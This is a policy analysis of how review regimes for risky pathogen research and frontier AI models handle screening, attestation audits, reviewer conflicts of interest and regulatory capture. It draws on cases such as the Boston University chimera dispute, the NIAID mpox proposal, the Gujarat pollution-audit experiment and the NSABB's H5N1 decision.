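According to GAO, the dual-use policies filtered projects by agent, then by type of experiment, then by potential for misuse, and agencies reported a total for each stage to the White House. The 200 to 300 figure covers only the first stage, so it counts projects that used any of the 15 listed agents. That would include a project that tested a drug against the Ebola virus without changing the virus.

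P3CO cases could also fall outside this group, because P3CO had no list of agents. It could apply, for example, to work on SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, which was not among the 15. The annual figures cannot be added up, because many projects run for several years and would be counted more than once.

Two of the four referrals were grants from 2013 that the funding pause had stopped, and HHS reviewed them in 2018 so that they could resume. The other two, which ASPR dates to 2019 and 2024, were the only new proposals referred in about seven years. A count this low is as consistent with accurate screening as with screening that missed proposals it should have referred. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know how many proposals NIAID's committee examined and decided not to refer, and why.

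### The Boston University dispute

In October 2022, a team led by virologist Mohsan Saeed at Boston University posted a paper on why the Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2 caused milder disease. The team had put Omicron's spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, into a strain from the start of the pandemic. According to Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?*, eight of ten especially susceptible mice infected with this hybrid virus, or chimera, died or had to be killed. The original strain killed all six mice, while Omicron usually causes mild disease. The hybrid was therefore less deadly than the original strain but more deadly than Omicron, so each side in the dispute could cite the comparison that supported its position.

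The university's biosafety committee and a city health board had approved the work, but NIAID had not reviewed it. Live Science's *Lab-made COVID-19 hybrid sparks controversy* reports that Emily Erbelding, who led NIAID's microbiology division, said the institute would have wanted to discuss the plan in advance and could have sent it to the department if it met the P3CO definition. The Boston team's director answered that the team had no duty to tell NIAID about work the institute had not funded, but conceded that "it is a murky world", according to Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*.

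The funding was harder to separate than that answer implied. The paper credited five NIH grants, and NIH asked the university to explain them. Waters (2022), the university's associate provost for research, replied that two had paid for shared equipment and that the team should not have cited the other three. One of those three, from NIAID, had helped pay for the system the team used to build the hybrid, but Waters maintained that the experiments did not arise directly from that grant and were outside its scope. On this account, P3CO did not apply because university money had paid for the experiments.

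Even with federal funding, the case might not have gone to review. Officials generally did not apply the guidance to experiments that scientists thought of after receiving a grant, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in The New York Times. The experiment also fell outside the Federal Select Agent Program. In November 2021, CDC had added hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the older SARS virus to the program's list, after an institution voluntarily disclosed its plans for such work, but the Boston hybrid combined two strains of SARS-CoV-2.

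P3CO gave duties to the funding agency and the department but not to researchers or universities, so oversight of similar experiments came to depend on whether the scientists chose to ask. The agency was responsible for flagging cases, but it did not know about the experiment, and the people who did were not required to flag it. Scientific American reported that two virologists at the Texas Biomedical Research Institute who planned nearly identical experiments did ask NIAID first. NIAID agreed, on condition that they stop and report back if the virus became significantly more harmful to animals or better at replicating.

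### Outcomes and attestations in the 2026 policy

The July 2026 policy defines research by its outcomes, which avoids the problem CDC had with its list, which covered one kind of coronavirus hybrid but not another. Lists can also be too broad. CDC officials told GAO that they kept SARS-CoV-2 itself off the select agent list because laboratories would have had to report every positive patient sample, and the law allowed emergency exemptions for only 60 days.

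The policy also defines some of its probability language. An experiment "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This is clearer than "reasonably anticipated" but still contains no number. *Mitigating risks from dual use research*, the Institute for Progress' earlier comments on revising the dual-use rules, recommended a questionnaire and numerical thresholds, such as a minimum reproduction number (how many people each case infects on average) for common respiratory pathogens. The policy has neither, and it does not define the "substantial risk" that separates banned research from research that may go to review.

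The institution must also attest that it has evaluated the proposal and that the researcher's answer is correct. A false negative attestation is a signed statement that a restricted project is unrestricted. Even after receiving the grant, the researcher should halt the project and inform the agency if it starts to look like potential DGOF research.

Institutions that receive federal life-science money must also assess research funded by others, and report any DGOF or potential DGOF research to their main federal funder once a year. Under these rules, Boston University would have had to assess the hybrid experiment and report it if it met either definition. But because reporting is annual, NIH might still have learned of it only after the experiment was over. The requirement does not cover laboratories that receive no federal money. In 2023, NSABB members said that closing the private-funding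 gap would probably take legislation, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2023).

The people who make the attestation know the experiment best, but they also have the most to lose from answering yes. The policy therefore lets the ITPRB, the new federal review body, randomly audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year. P3CO's review group had no comparable way to look for cases that nobody had referred.

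### What a one-in-four audit can catch

Suppose *k* attestations are false, the ITPRB audits a random quarter of all negative attestations, and an audit always exposes a false one. Each false attestation then has a 75 percent chance of going undetected. The chance that all of them go undetected is about 0.75^k, so the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − 0.75^k. The other columns show what happens if auditors miss some false attestations or check fewer cases.

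| False attestations | 25% audited, every audit succeeds | 25% audited, half of audits succeed | 10% audited, every audit succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 13% | 10% |
| 5 | 76% | 49% | 41% |
| 10 | 94% | 74% | 65% |

The first column of results is a best case because the policy permits audits of up to 25 percent but does not require any. A false attestation may also be an honest misjudgment, and an auditor reading the same proposal could make the same mistake.

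If ten attestations are false, a one-in-four audit has a 94 percent chance of catching at least one, but on average it finds only two or three. That can be good enough when there are many cases and each does little harm. One discovery may expose a misunderstanding shared by a whole department, and the threat of losing federal funding for up to five years gives everyone a reason to be careful.

Sampling works badly when a single project could cause the harm. If one laboratory wrongly attests that a pandemic-capable virus is harmless, the audit has a three in four chance of missing it, and an audit done after the experiment cannot undo an escape. One public comment sent to NSABB (2023) similarly argued that even if 90 percent of qualifying research were reviewed, one unreviewed study could still do too much damage.

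Funding agencies also review attestations, so the audit is not the only check. If an agency caught half of all false attestations and the audit caught a quarter of the rest, a single false attestation would have about a 63 percent chance of being discovered. To raise that chance for the worst cases, the ITPRB would have to stop selecting attestations purely at random. It could examine every negative attestation for work on, say, influenza viruses that spread through the air, and sample the rest.

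### The cost of a broad trigger

Critics object that broad definitions cover a lot of harmless or useful work. Pei-Yong Shi, a virologist in Texas whose team was developing antiviral drugs, wanted to find out whether SARS-CoV-2 could become resistant to them. Shi told Scientific American that NIH had not made clear which experiments were allowed. Making a pathogen resistant to treatment is one of the seven outcomes, but drug developers also do it to learn whether a drug will keep working.

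The requirement of significant negative consequences should screen out most harmless projects, but someone has to make and document that judgment for each project. NSABB found that some institutions had voluntarily extended their dual-use reviews to all their pathogen research, and that the added burden varied with the size of their portfolios. The board still recommended covering every pathogen, because it thought lists of pathogens adapted too slowly.

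Unclear rules can also suppress research they do not cover. David Ho, a virologist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that he had scaled back a study of how SARS-CoV-2 evades antibody drugs and left the results unpublished because he was concerned about how NIAID officials would see it, even though NIAID had not funded the experiments. Some of the mutations the study identified later appeared in offshoots of Omicron.

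The strength of the objection depends on what happens to a project that meets the trigger. Under the NSABB's proposal, a project caught by mistake would have gone through an unnecessary review. The 2026 policy uses the same seven outcomes to define both the research that needs review and the research it bans, so an overcautious reading of those outcomes can end a useful project.

### Which AI models should be covered

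Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director decides which models count as covered, but only after a developer chooses to ask. This is weaker than P3CO, because NIAID at least saw every proposal for its funding.

Requiring developers to attest that a model is not covered would help only if they knew the threshold, and the order's benchmark is classified. According to Axios, companies not invited to the White House briefings in August did not know what the framework contained either. The government could publish a rougher test for developers to run themselves, with a cutoff low enough that any model near the classified threshold would exceed it and go to the NSA.

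**Compute or capability.** A rule can cover models according to the computing power used to train them or according to what they can do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A compute threshold has the strengths and weaknesses of a pathogen list. Developers can tell before training whether it applies, and the answer is hard to dispute, but it will miss a smaller model that better training has made dangerous. A capability threshold, like the outcome-based definitions of 2026, is based directly on the danger, but a model has to be tested to determine whether the rule covers it.

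A compute threshold and a capability test can be used in sequence, as the filters in the dual-use policies were. Every model above the threshold must be given a short capability test, and the result determines whether it goes to full review. The threshold would have to be low, because models below it would not be tested.

If "state-of-the-art" in the August framework means the best models of the moment, whether a model is covered will depend on how it compares with its rivals. A model able to hack into power companies would be covered this year but might not be next year, once rivals had overtaken it, even though it would be just as dangerous. A fixed capability threshold avoids this but covers more models every year as the field improves.

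**Open models.** The framework's exclusion of open models resembles P3CO's blanket exemptions because it depends on how a developer distributes a model, not on what the model can do. Axios reported that, under the text, no part of the framework can be read as restricting open models after their release either. That clause has a practical justification, since a release can't be undone, but this is no reason to skip a review beforehand. If open models lag behind closed ones, the exclusion may matter little at first, but it will matter once an open model reaches the level of danger that led the government to test closed ones.

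**Modified versions.** Developers update models after release, connect them to new tools and let customers train them further. Reviewing every change would overwhelm the reviewers, but reviewing only the original model would leave the same gap that let experiments conceived after a grant was awarded escape P3CO review. NIAID's condition for the Texas team suggests a compromise. A developer could rerun an agreed set of tests after each substantial change and return for review if the scores rose by more than a set amount. Random audits would suit these updates, which are numerous and mostly minor.

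Auditing one in four claims that a model falls below the threshold would be much less suitable for new frontier models, because a single wrong claim could have serious consequences and the audit would probably miss it. There are few enough of these models for a review body to check every claim.

**Models used only inside a company.** The order's review period is tied to when a developer gives a model to outside partners. A model used only by the company's own staff never triggers it, although the risks of theft, misuse and accidents in testing remain. The Accord's internal controls apply to such models, but each company runs its own. For government review to cover them, it would have to be triggered by the first internal use of a model above a given capability. A more modest precedent is the 2026 pathogen policy's annual reports on privately funded research. The government could make similar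 reports on unreleased models a condition of federal contracts with AI companies, though it would need them more than once a year.

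## Choosing reviewers who have no conflicts of interest

People who know enough to judge a pathogen experiment or an AI model often stand to gain or lose from the decision. That stake is a conflict of interest if it could bias their judgment, whether or not it does.

Some conflicts of interest are personal. A virologist may hold a grant for similar experiments or be racing the applicant to publish, and an AI evaluator may own shares in the developer. A review body can replace that person. Replacing people does not help when an agency both promotes and polices a field, because any new official takes over both jobs. It also does not help when the applicant pays the reviewer, because any auditor, however honest, may lose the client by reporting bad news. To remove that pressure, someone other than the applicant has to choose the auditor and set the fee.

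### An institute that funded, performed and referred research

Most criticism of the pathogen regimes concerned NIAID's multiple roles, not the private interests of its staff. The institute funded research at universities and ran its own laboratories. Under P3CO, it also decided which proposals to refer for review and made the final funding decision.

NIAID screened only proposals that it was already considering funding. According to ASPR, NIH's peer reviewers had found that all four referred projects had scientific merit before the department saw them. By then NIAID had reason to want a project to go ahead, and referring it meant delay, more paperwork and a possible refusal.

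The evidence that this distorted referrals is indirect, since the low count could result from either careful screening or reluctance to refer. But an agency with nothing at stake could have reported the same number and raised much less suspicion.

### The mpox proposal

The best-documented dispute over NIAID's position concerns an experiment by one of its scientists. The mpox virus has two main types, or clades. Clade I, found in Central Africa, is deadlier, while clade II, from West Africa, spreads more easily and caused the 2022 US outbreak. The Hill's *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research* recounts that in September 2022, NIAID virologist Bernard Moss told *Science* magazine he planned to insert clade I genes into clade II virus to learn what makes the disease severe.

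A virus built this way could have killed up to 15 percent of the people it infected, and each patient could have infected up to 2.4 others on average, according to *Fauci's institute hid mpox gain-of-function plans from Congress and the media*, by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of such research. Nobody is known to have made such a virus.

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee began asking about the experiment in October 2022. For nearly a year and a half, HHS and NIH told them that nobody had formally proposed or planned it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents* (2024) lists these statements:

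- a letter from HHS in April 2023
- a letter from Moss in June 2023
- written statements that September from Moss, the director of NIAID's in-house research and an NIH biosafety official

In October 2023 the committee's leaders, McMorris Rodgers and Griffith (2023), threatened NIH with a subpoena. In March 2024 investigators read the key documents, including minutes showing that NIH's Institutional Biosafety Committee had approved the project on June 30, 2015.

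In a June 2024 interim report, the committee's Republican staff charged that HHS, NIH and NIAID had "repeatedly obstructed and misled the Committee" and called the deception "potentially criminal". The staff wrote that they no longer trusted NIH and NIAID to oversee their own research on potential pandemic pathogens. They also objected to the federal policy issued that May, which left funding agencies mainly responsible for oversight. They argued that in almost any other field, people would recognize this as a conflict of interest. The staff wanted final approval of gain-of-function research to move from NIH to a "wholly independent" entity, according to ASCP's *House Republicans Pushing To Crack Down On "Gain-Of-Function" Research By NIH* (2024).

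HHS conceded that the project had been approved but said that the experiment "was never conducted, which the committee knows." Its spokesperson added that NIH follows strict biosafety measures and that the committee was looking for a problem where none existed. The committee's staff replied that HHS had produced no laboratory notebooks, emails or other records to prove the work never happened. They also noted that the project lost its clearance under the Federal Select Agent Program in May 2023, after the committee started asking questions. That timing looks bad for NIH, though an agency might also cancel an unused clearance once someone drew attention to it.

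The minutes prove that the denials of a formal proposal were false. They do not show that Moss's team did the experiment, or that the biosafety committee was wrong to approve it. And only one party's staff wrote the report. Even so, NIH was plainly in an awkward position. The scientist worked for NIAID, an NIH committee approved the proposal, and the same organizations supplied the answers when Congress asked about it. The House staff suspected that NIAID officials had misled their superiors at NIH and HHS. If so, HHS depended for its facts on the institute it was meant to supervise.

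The P3CO framework would probably not have brought in any other reviewers. Mpox did not count as a potential pandemic pathogen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project*. The funding pause in force in 2015 covered only influenza, SARS and MERS. An independent review body would have made no difference to this proposal unless the rules had also required that body to review it.

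The committee returned to NIH's supervision of its own laboratories in June 2026. After prosecutors charged two NIH scientists with conspiring to smuggle mpox samples into the country, the committee asked about biosafety oversight in its *Letter to Director Bhattacharya* (2026).

### Institutions that review their own scientists

Universities have a smaller version of NIAID's conflict. A grant brings a university money and prestige, and the committee that reviews the work consists largely of the applicant's colleagues, who may need the same approval for their own work the next year.

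NIH's in-house laboratories have similar committees. The biosafety committee at its Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Montana is mostly laboratory representatives and other staff, according to meeting minutes from NIH (2025). It also has at least three local members with no affiliation to the laboratory, two of whom missed the meeting. An outsider who attends can ask why an experiment is necessary, but may not know enough virology to challenge the answer.

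The July 2026 policy relies heavily on local committees. Their members must not have conflicts of interest with the research they review, but each institution enforces this rule itself, and the rule does not cover the institution's own interest in winning the grant. The committee and the researcher also jointly prepare the risk-benefit assessment that the committee is supposed to scrutinize.

An agency may treat a researcher's violation as the university's own and penalize the university for it. This gives the university a strong reason to catch problems before it signs an attestation, but it may also make the university reluctant to report a mistake it finds afterward.

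Outside members would help, but the policy only encourages institutions to include people from the local community. Boston offers a stronger model, since both the university's committee and a city health board had to approve the hybrid coronavirus experiment. The board had no share in the grants, but its approval did not prevent the later dispute.

### Four ways to separate reviewers from funders

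Officials and legislators have tried or proposed four arrangements for moving the central review away from the funder.

| Body | Members | Protection against conflicts | Power over funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS review group under P3CO | Federal officials | Sat outside NIH | Advised; NIAID decided |
| ITPRB | Officials and outside specialists | Must name members and confirm that they have no conflicts | Recommends; the funding agency decides |
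| Board in the Risky Research Review Act | Nine members, eight from outside government | Three-year bar on federal employees, ethics review, recusal or removal | Must approve high-risk proposals |
| Separate biosafety authority | Permanent staff | Independent of research funding | Set by Congress |

Members of the HHS group did not run the grant programs they reviewed, and their record suggests some independence. They found the pandemic-pathogen parts of both new proposals unacceptable, and NIAID did not fund those parts. However, the group belonged to the same department as NIH and judged only the cases that NIAID sent. HHS also kept the members' names secret, so outsiders could not check for personal conflicts.

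The 2026 policy requires the new ITPRB to provide its members' names, "confirming that they have no conflicts of interest." It does not define a conflict, specify how far back to look, or assign anyone to verify the confirmation. The rule for university committees covers only conflicts with research under review, but the ITPRB's rule has no such limit. Under a strict reading, a virologist with any federal grant for risky research might be ineligible, but under a loose one, the same virologist could judge a proposal from a rival or a friend.

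The ITPRB's charter will have to specify how to choose reviewers who have no conflicts of interest. The policy calls for specialists in more than a dozen fields, from microbiology and clinical medicine to cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. This range makes it easier to find members without conflicts, since an expert in laboratory safety seldom competes for virology grants. But only a few members will be able to predict what a particular mutation might do, and they are the most likely to have conflicts.

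ASPR describes using a federally funded research and development center as a way to preserve the body's independence. The center can handle meetings, records and conflict checks separately from the grant programs. But if the center's main sponsor also funds pathogen research, the staff will have a reason to keep that sponsor happy.

The funding agencies still set up the ITPRB together, and they make the final decisions because it can only recommend. The ITPRB must report publicly each year on its recommendations, which should make it embarrassing for an agency to ignore one.

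**The Risky Research Review Act.** Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters introduced the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) to create a Life Sciences Research Security Board outside the funding agencies. The president would appoint an executive director, five life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. Everyone but the director would have to come from outside government. The 2024 text of the bill required Senate consent for these appointments, while the 2025 text sends only the director's nomination, and any second-term nominations, to a Senate committee. That committee sent the bill to the full Senate without amendment in September 2025.

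The bill's conflict rules are the most detailed of the four:

- No member may have been a federal employee in the three years before appointment.
- At most four members at a time may be current or former employees or subcontractors of NIAID, the defense, homeland security and energy departments, or the office of the Director of National Intelligence.
- The board and the Office of Government Ethics must write conflict criteria within 180 days and check members against them, both on appointment and periodically afterward.
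- Members must disclose any part they have played in high-risk research, past or present. The bill treats this as a potential conflict, and if the ethics office finds an actual one, the board must manage it, for example by recusal or removal.
- The ethics office must tell Congress about a potential conflict within three days of learning of it.

The cap on former employees covers employees and subcontractors but does not mention grant holders, so a university virologist who depends on NIAID funding might not count toward it. The general conflict criteria could still apply to that person, depending on how the board writes them.

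In *A Risky Review of Research* (2024), the biosecurity and biosafety specialists Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz raised the opposite worry about an earlier version of the bill. They warned that broad conflict rules would exclude scientists who had done high-risk research and leave the board without the knowledge to weigh risks and benefits. The 2025 text is milder because it treats experience with such research as a reason for scrutiny, not automatic disqualification. But the board's five life scientists cannot cover every kind of pathogen, and if the only coronavirus specialist has to step aside, the others must decide without that expertise. The bill could meet much of this objection by letting the board consult outside specialists who do not vote.

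At the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Risky Research* (2024) hearing, Gerald Parker, a biosecurity specialist at Texas A&M University, made a broader proposal. He wanted Congress to gather security-related biosafety work in one independent authority, separate from research funding and clearly accountable for results. The authority would also pay for biosafety research and support training. This is the best answer to the shortage of independent experts, because the authority could develop its own instead of borrowing them from the field. It is also the slowest and most expensive option, because it needs a statute and a lasting budget. Staff who leave the laboratory for good may also lose touch with current methods.

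### AI auditors that developers choose and pay

Under the Accord, each of the six companies hires its own outside auditor. In the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objected that the agreement does not define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The article's examples are useful, but Desai also has a conflict of interest, as someone who runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications.

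An auditor might have helped design the controls it is now checking. A company might also agree with the auditor on a scope that leaves out the main risks, then publish a favorable report that customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to submit to independent quality checks. Disclosure would let readers discount a doubtful report. But the auditor would still know that the company could replace it if it disliked the findings.

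Other industries have had this problem for decades. Companies pay the accountants who audit them, and bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. The best evidence on how to fix it comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution in India.

### The Gujarat pollution-audit experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how economists worked with the state regulator to change that arrangement for some plants and compare the results.

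The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution and a small profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
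3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a plant met the pollution limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Plants responded by reducing their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

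Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same firm's work under the two systems, so the new system did not succeed just by attracting more honest auditors.

Several safeguards in the old system, which a designer of AI audits might think sufficient, did little good while plants could choose a lenient auditor and the regulator rarely checked the work. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

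The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. They argued that the parts support one another. Without checks, auditors could keep a higher fee without doing better work, and with checks alone, they would still want a reputation for leniency. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide, using software so that neither the regulator nor the auditors could influence the choice. Plants now pay a set fee, and academic auditors recheck the work, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study. 3ie attributes the reform partly to broad agreement, even among industries and auditors, that the old system was failing.

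An AI audit scheme could copy the random assignment and the common fund fairly directly. Companies could pay into the fund in proportion to their size, and CAISI or another body could pick each company's auditor at random from a list of qualified firms. Six companies need far fewer auditors than 473 plants, but they would want strict guarantees that auditors won't carry secrets from one company to a rival.

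With only six audits, a 20 percent sample would recheck about one, so it would be better for a second team to repeat some of the tests in every audit. Paying auditors for agreeing with the second team could also backfire. Two competent engineers who measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar readings, but a skilled AI tester may find a dangerous capability that the second team misses, and a bonus for agreement would discourage the tester from reporting it.

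Better audits may also change less in AI than they did in Gujarat. The dirtiest plants there cut pollution because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for readings far above the limit. The Accord has no such penalty for a bad report.

### Shares, former employers and access to models

Outside evaluators that refuse fees from developers can still have other ties to them. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, is funded by donations. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and, in its reports on companies, to disclose any that remain. But developers have given METR access to models and free computing, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This support is valuable, and developers can withdraw it.

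METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and has said she sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a real or perceived conflict of interest. Selling shares removes a reviewer's direct financial interest in the developer's success. A review body would also need to ask about shares in competitors, since a reviewer who holds them may profit when a rival's release is delayed. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, so a strict rule against holding shares may exclude recent employees for months.

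When Barnes left OpenAI, she also signed an agreement that included a promise not to disparage the company, though she later learned it was probably unenforceable. A disclosure form that covers only money would miss a promise like that. Reviewers should have to disclose any agreement that limits what they may say about a developer, and the developer should release them from it before they begin the review.

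Banning everyone with ties to a developer would leave too few qualified reviewers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's frontier AI law, lists 18 writers and advisers, and discloses that one had moved to Anthropic and another to OpenAI by the time it was published. Readers need at least that much disclosure. A review body should also require members to declare any job discussions with a developer as soon as they begin, because a reviewer who hopes to join a company has as much reason to please it as one who recently left.

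A reviewer's dependence on developers for access is harder to fix than its ownership of their shares, because only the developers can grant access. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early tests as informal and acknowledged that it had no formal access commitments from developers. It has since gained much deeper access. For a 2026 study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read their chains of thought, the working notes that models write before answering. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published but had no editorial control over its report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of the announcement. This arrangement protects METR's conclusions better than one that lets companies edit the report. But a company could still keep METR from publishing the evidence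 that made a conclusion convincing, or decline to take part next time.

Confidentiality can also hinder disclosure. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which apply to METR's relationships with developers and its funding as well as to access. Some of this information may deserve protection, but outsiders need to know about financial and working relationships to judge a conflict. A review body should decide in advance which of those facts its members and auditors must always publish.

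Government evaluators such as CAISI and the British AI Security Institute are publicly funded, so they don't need to win clients. CAISI still depends on agreements that developers may decline. It also has a mild form of NIAID's problem, because its parent, the Commerce Department, promotes American industry. If CAISI gained the power to block releases, its officials would be restraining companies that their own department is trying to help.

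### Conflict rules and what they cost

A review body that excluded everyone with a conflict would lose most of its experts, but it can take advice from people with a stake while keeping them out of the decision. For AI audits under the Accord, rules on how auditors are selected, paid and given access should come first, because personal disclosure does not protect an auditor whom the developer can drop. A government body should start by separating the final decision from any agency whose success depends on the work going ahead.

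| Rule | Cost |
|---|---|
| Define conflicts in writing, including shares, grants, rivalries, jobs in the past three years, job talks and promises not to criticize | Excludes some well-informed people and invites arguments over borderline cases |
| Let specialists with conflicts answer questions, but keep them out of drafting and voting | Takes longer, and specialists can still influence the result by what they leave out |
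| Have an outside ethics office check disclosures and order recusals | Requires staff and reduces members' privacy |
| Appoint a substitute in each specialty so that a recusal leaves no gap | Means recruiting, vetting and paying more people from a small field |
| Give referral and the final decision to a body that neither funds nor promotes the work | Usually requires legislation, a new budget and time to build expertise |
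| Assign auditors at random from a qualified list and pay them a set fee from a common fund | Prevents a company from picking the most suitable auditor; in Gujarat the fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying |
| Bar auditors from checking controls they helped to design | Shrinks the pool and costs firms consulting work |
| Have a second team repeat some tests in every audit | Adds expense and gives more people access to secrets |
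| Guarantee access in writing, so that a developer cannot withdraw it after a bad report | Gives developers less control over their schedules and raises the risk of leaks |

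## Preventing and detecting capture of the reviewers

Conflict-of-interest rules apply to individual reviewers. They cannot prevent capture, which is what scholars of regulation call a review body's lasting bias toward the people it reviews. Capture can happen even if no member owns shares or holds a grant, because members may depend on applicants for their facts, or come to see the work as applicants do after years in the same field.

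### What capture means

The best-known account of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's 1971 paper, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. It argues that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors or prop up prices, and that politicians supply it in return for votes and money. On this view, a regulator that favors an industry is doing what the industry wanted from the start.

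In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard for capture, partly because people had come to use the term for almost any regulation they disliked. They reserved it for cases in which an industry, through deliberate action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it in the industry's favor, and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the shift.

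That definition covers only industries. In pathogen research and AI, political leaders can also bend a review body toward their own ends, so four routes to capture matter here:

- **Material reward.** Reviewers hope for jobs, grants or fees from the people they review.
- **Dependence on information.** Reviewers learn most of what they know from the applicant, who chooses what to show them.
- **Shared outlook.** Reviewers and applicants trained together and take the same things for granted. *A Bio-Responsibility Strategy for Gain-of-Function Research Oversight*, published by Think Global Health (2025), argues that when research funders do the oversight, they put scientific inquiry first, sometimes at the expense of safety.
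- **Political control.** Officials who can dismiss reviewers or overrule them push decisions toward the results they want.

Conflict-of-interest rules mainly address capture through material reward. A virologist with no grants at stake may still sincerely think that people outside the field exaggerate its dangers.

### Telling capture from honest agreement

Reviewers who keep siding with applicants may be right. Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of NIH's science policy office, told the Senate in *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* (2024) that well-meaning experts disagree about the risks and benefits of pathogen research, and that some subjectivity is unavoidable. She also warned against a scientific version of "minority rule", in which a few vocal critics outweigh most of the experts. By that reasoning, a board that rejects the critics' view may be following the evidence.

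The two explanations do predict different things, though.

| What to look at | Honest agreement | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions over several years | Some go against each side | They keep favoring the same side |
| A change of mind | Follows new facts that also persuade outsiders | Follows pressure, or a one-sided account of the facts |
| Sources of information | Include people with no stake | Mostly the applicant and close colleagues |
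| Votes | Members with and without ties to the field vote alike | Members split according to their ties |
| A second review by people without ties | Usually reaches the same result | Often reaches a less favorable one |

None of these signs is enough on its own to show capture. Members from different fields may disagree because they know different things, for example, and a second team can make its own mistakes. Because capture is a lasting bias, a single bad decision cannot establish it either.

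### The NSABB's reversal on H5N1

The NSABB's handling of the two ferret studies in 2011 and 2012 is a good case for these tests. The board reversed itself within about four months and published the reasons on both sides. One of its members accused officials of arranging the result.

Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led one study, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other. In December 2011 the board recommended that journals publish both papers without the details needed to misuse the work. Wolinetz called the advice unprecedented. It also went against the researchers, who had submitted the full papers for publication, so it is hard to argue that virologists already controlled the board.

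At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012, participants discussed unpublished data and the authors clarified their findings. That month, Fouchier said publicly that the altered virus was less transmissible and less harmful than early press reports had suggested, according to the medical news service MDedge. Both teams then revised their papers.

HHS reconvened the board in a closed meeting on March 29 and 30. The members read the new versions, questioned the authors, heard from influenza and security experts, and received a classified briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

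The majority and minority disagreed about what Fouchier's paper contained. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought the altered viruses did spread that way and seemed as harmful as the original strain, so the paper would soon help someone misuse the research.

The members also disagreed about the benefits. Most expected the mutation data to help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds and other animals. The dissenters answered that natural viruses might evolve differently, and that existing surveillance could not spot a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

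Michael Osterholm, who directs an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's. In April he wrote a letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government. Osterholm believed that NIH staff had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", but he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive.

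His complaints were specific, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012):

- The experts who discussed how easily others could copy the experiments did the same kind of research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them.
- Nobody who worked on the front line of H5N1 surveillance was there to judge whether the data would help.
- The security briefing was "useless" and ignored the risk that careless or rogue scientists would repeat the work in unsafe laboratories.
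- The board heard no data on whether the mutations would help anyone develop vaccines or drugs.

Osterholm's center publishes CIDRAP News, which discloses the connection. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, a report from *Nature*, gives the same account of the central charge. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in full, said Osterholm had made valid points.

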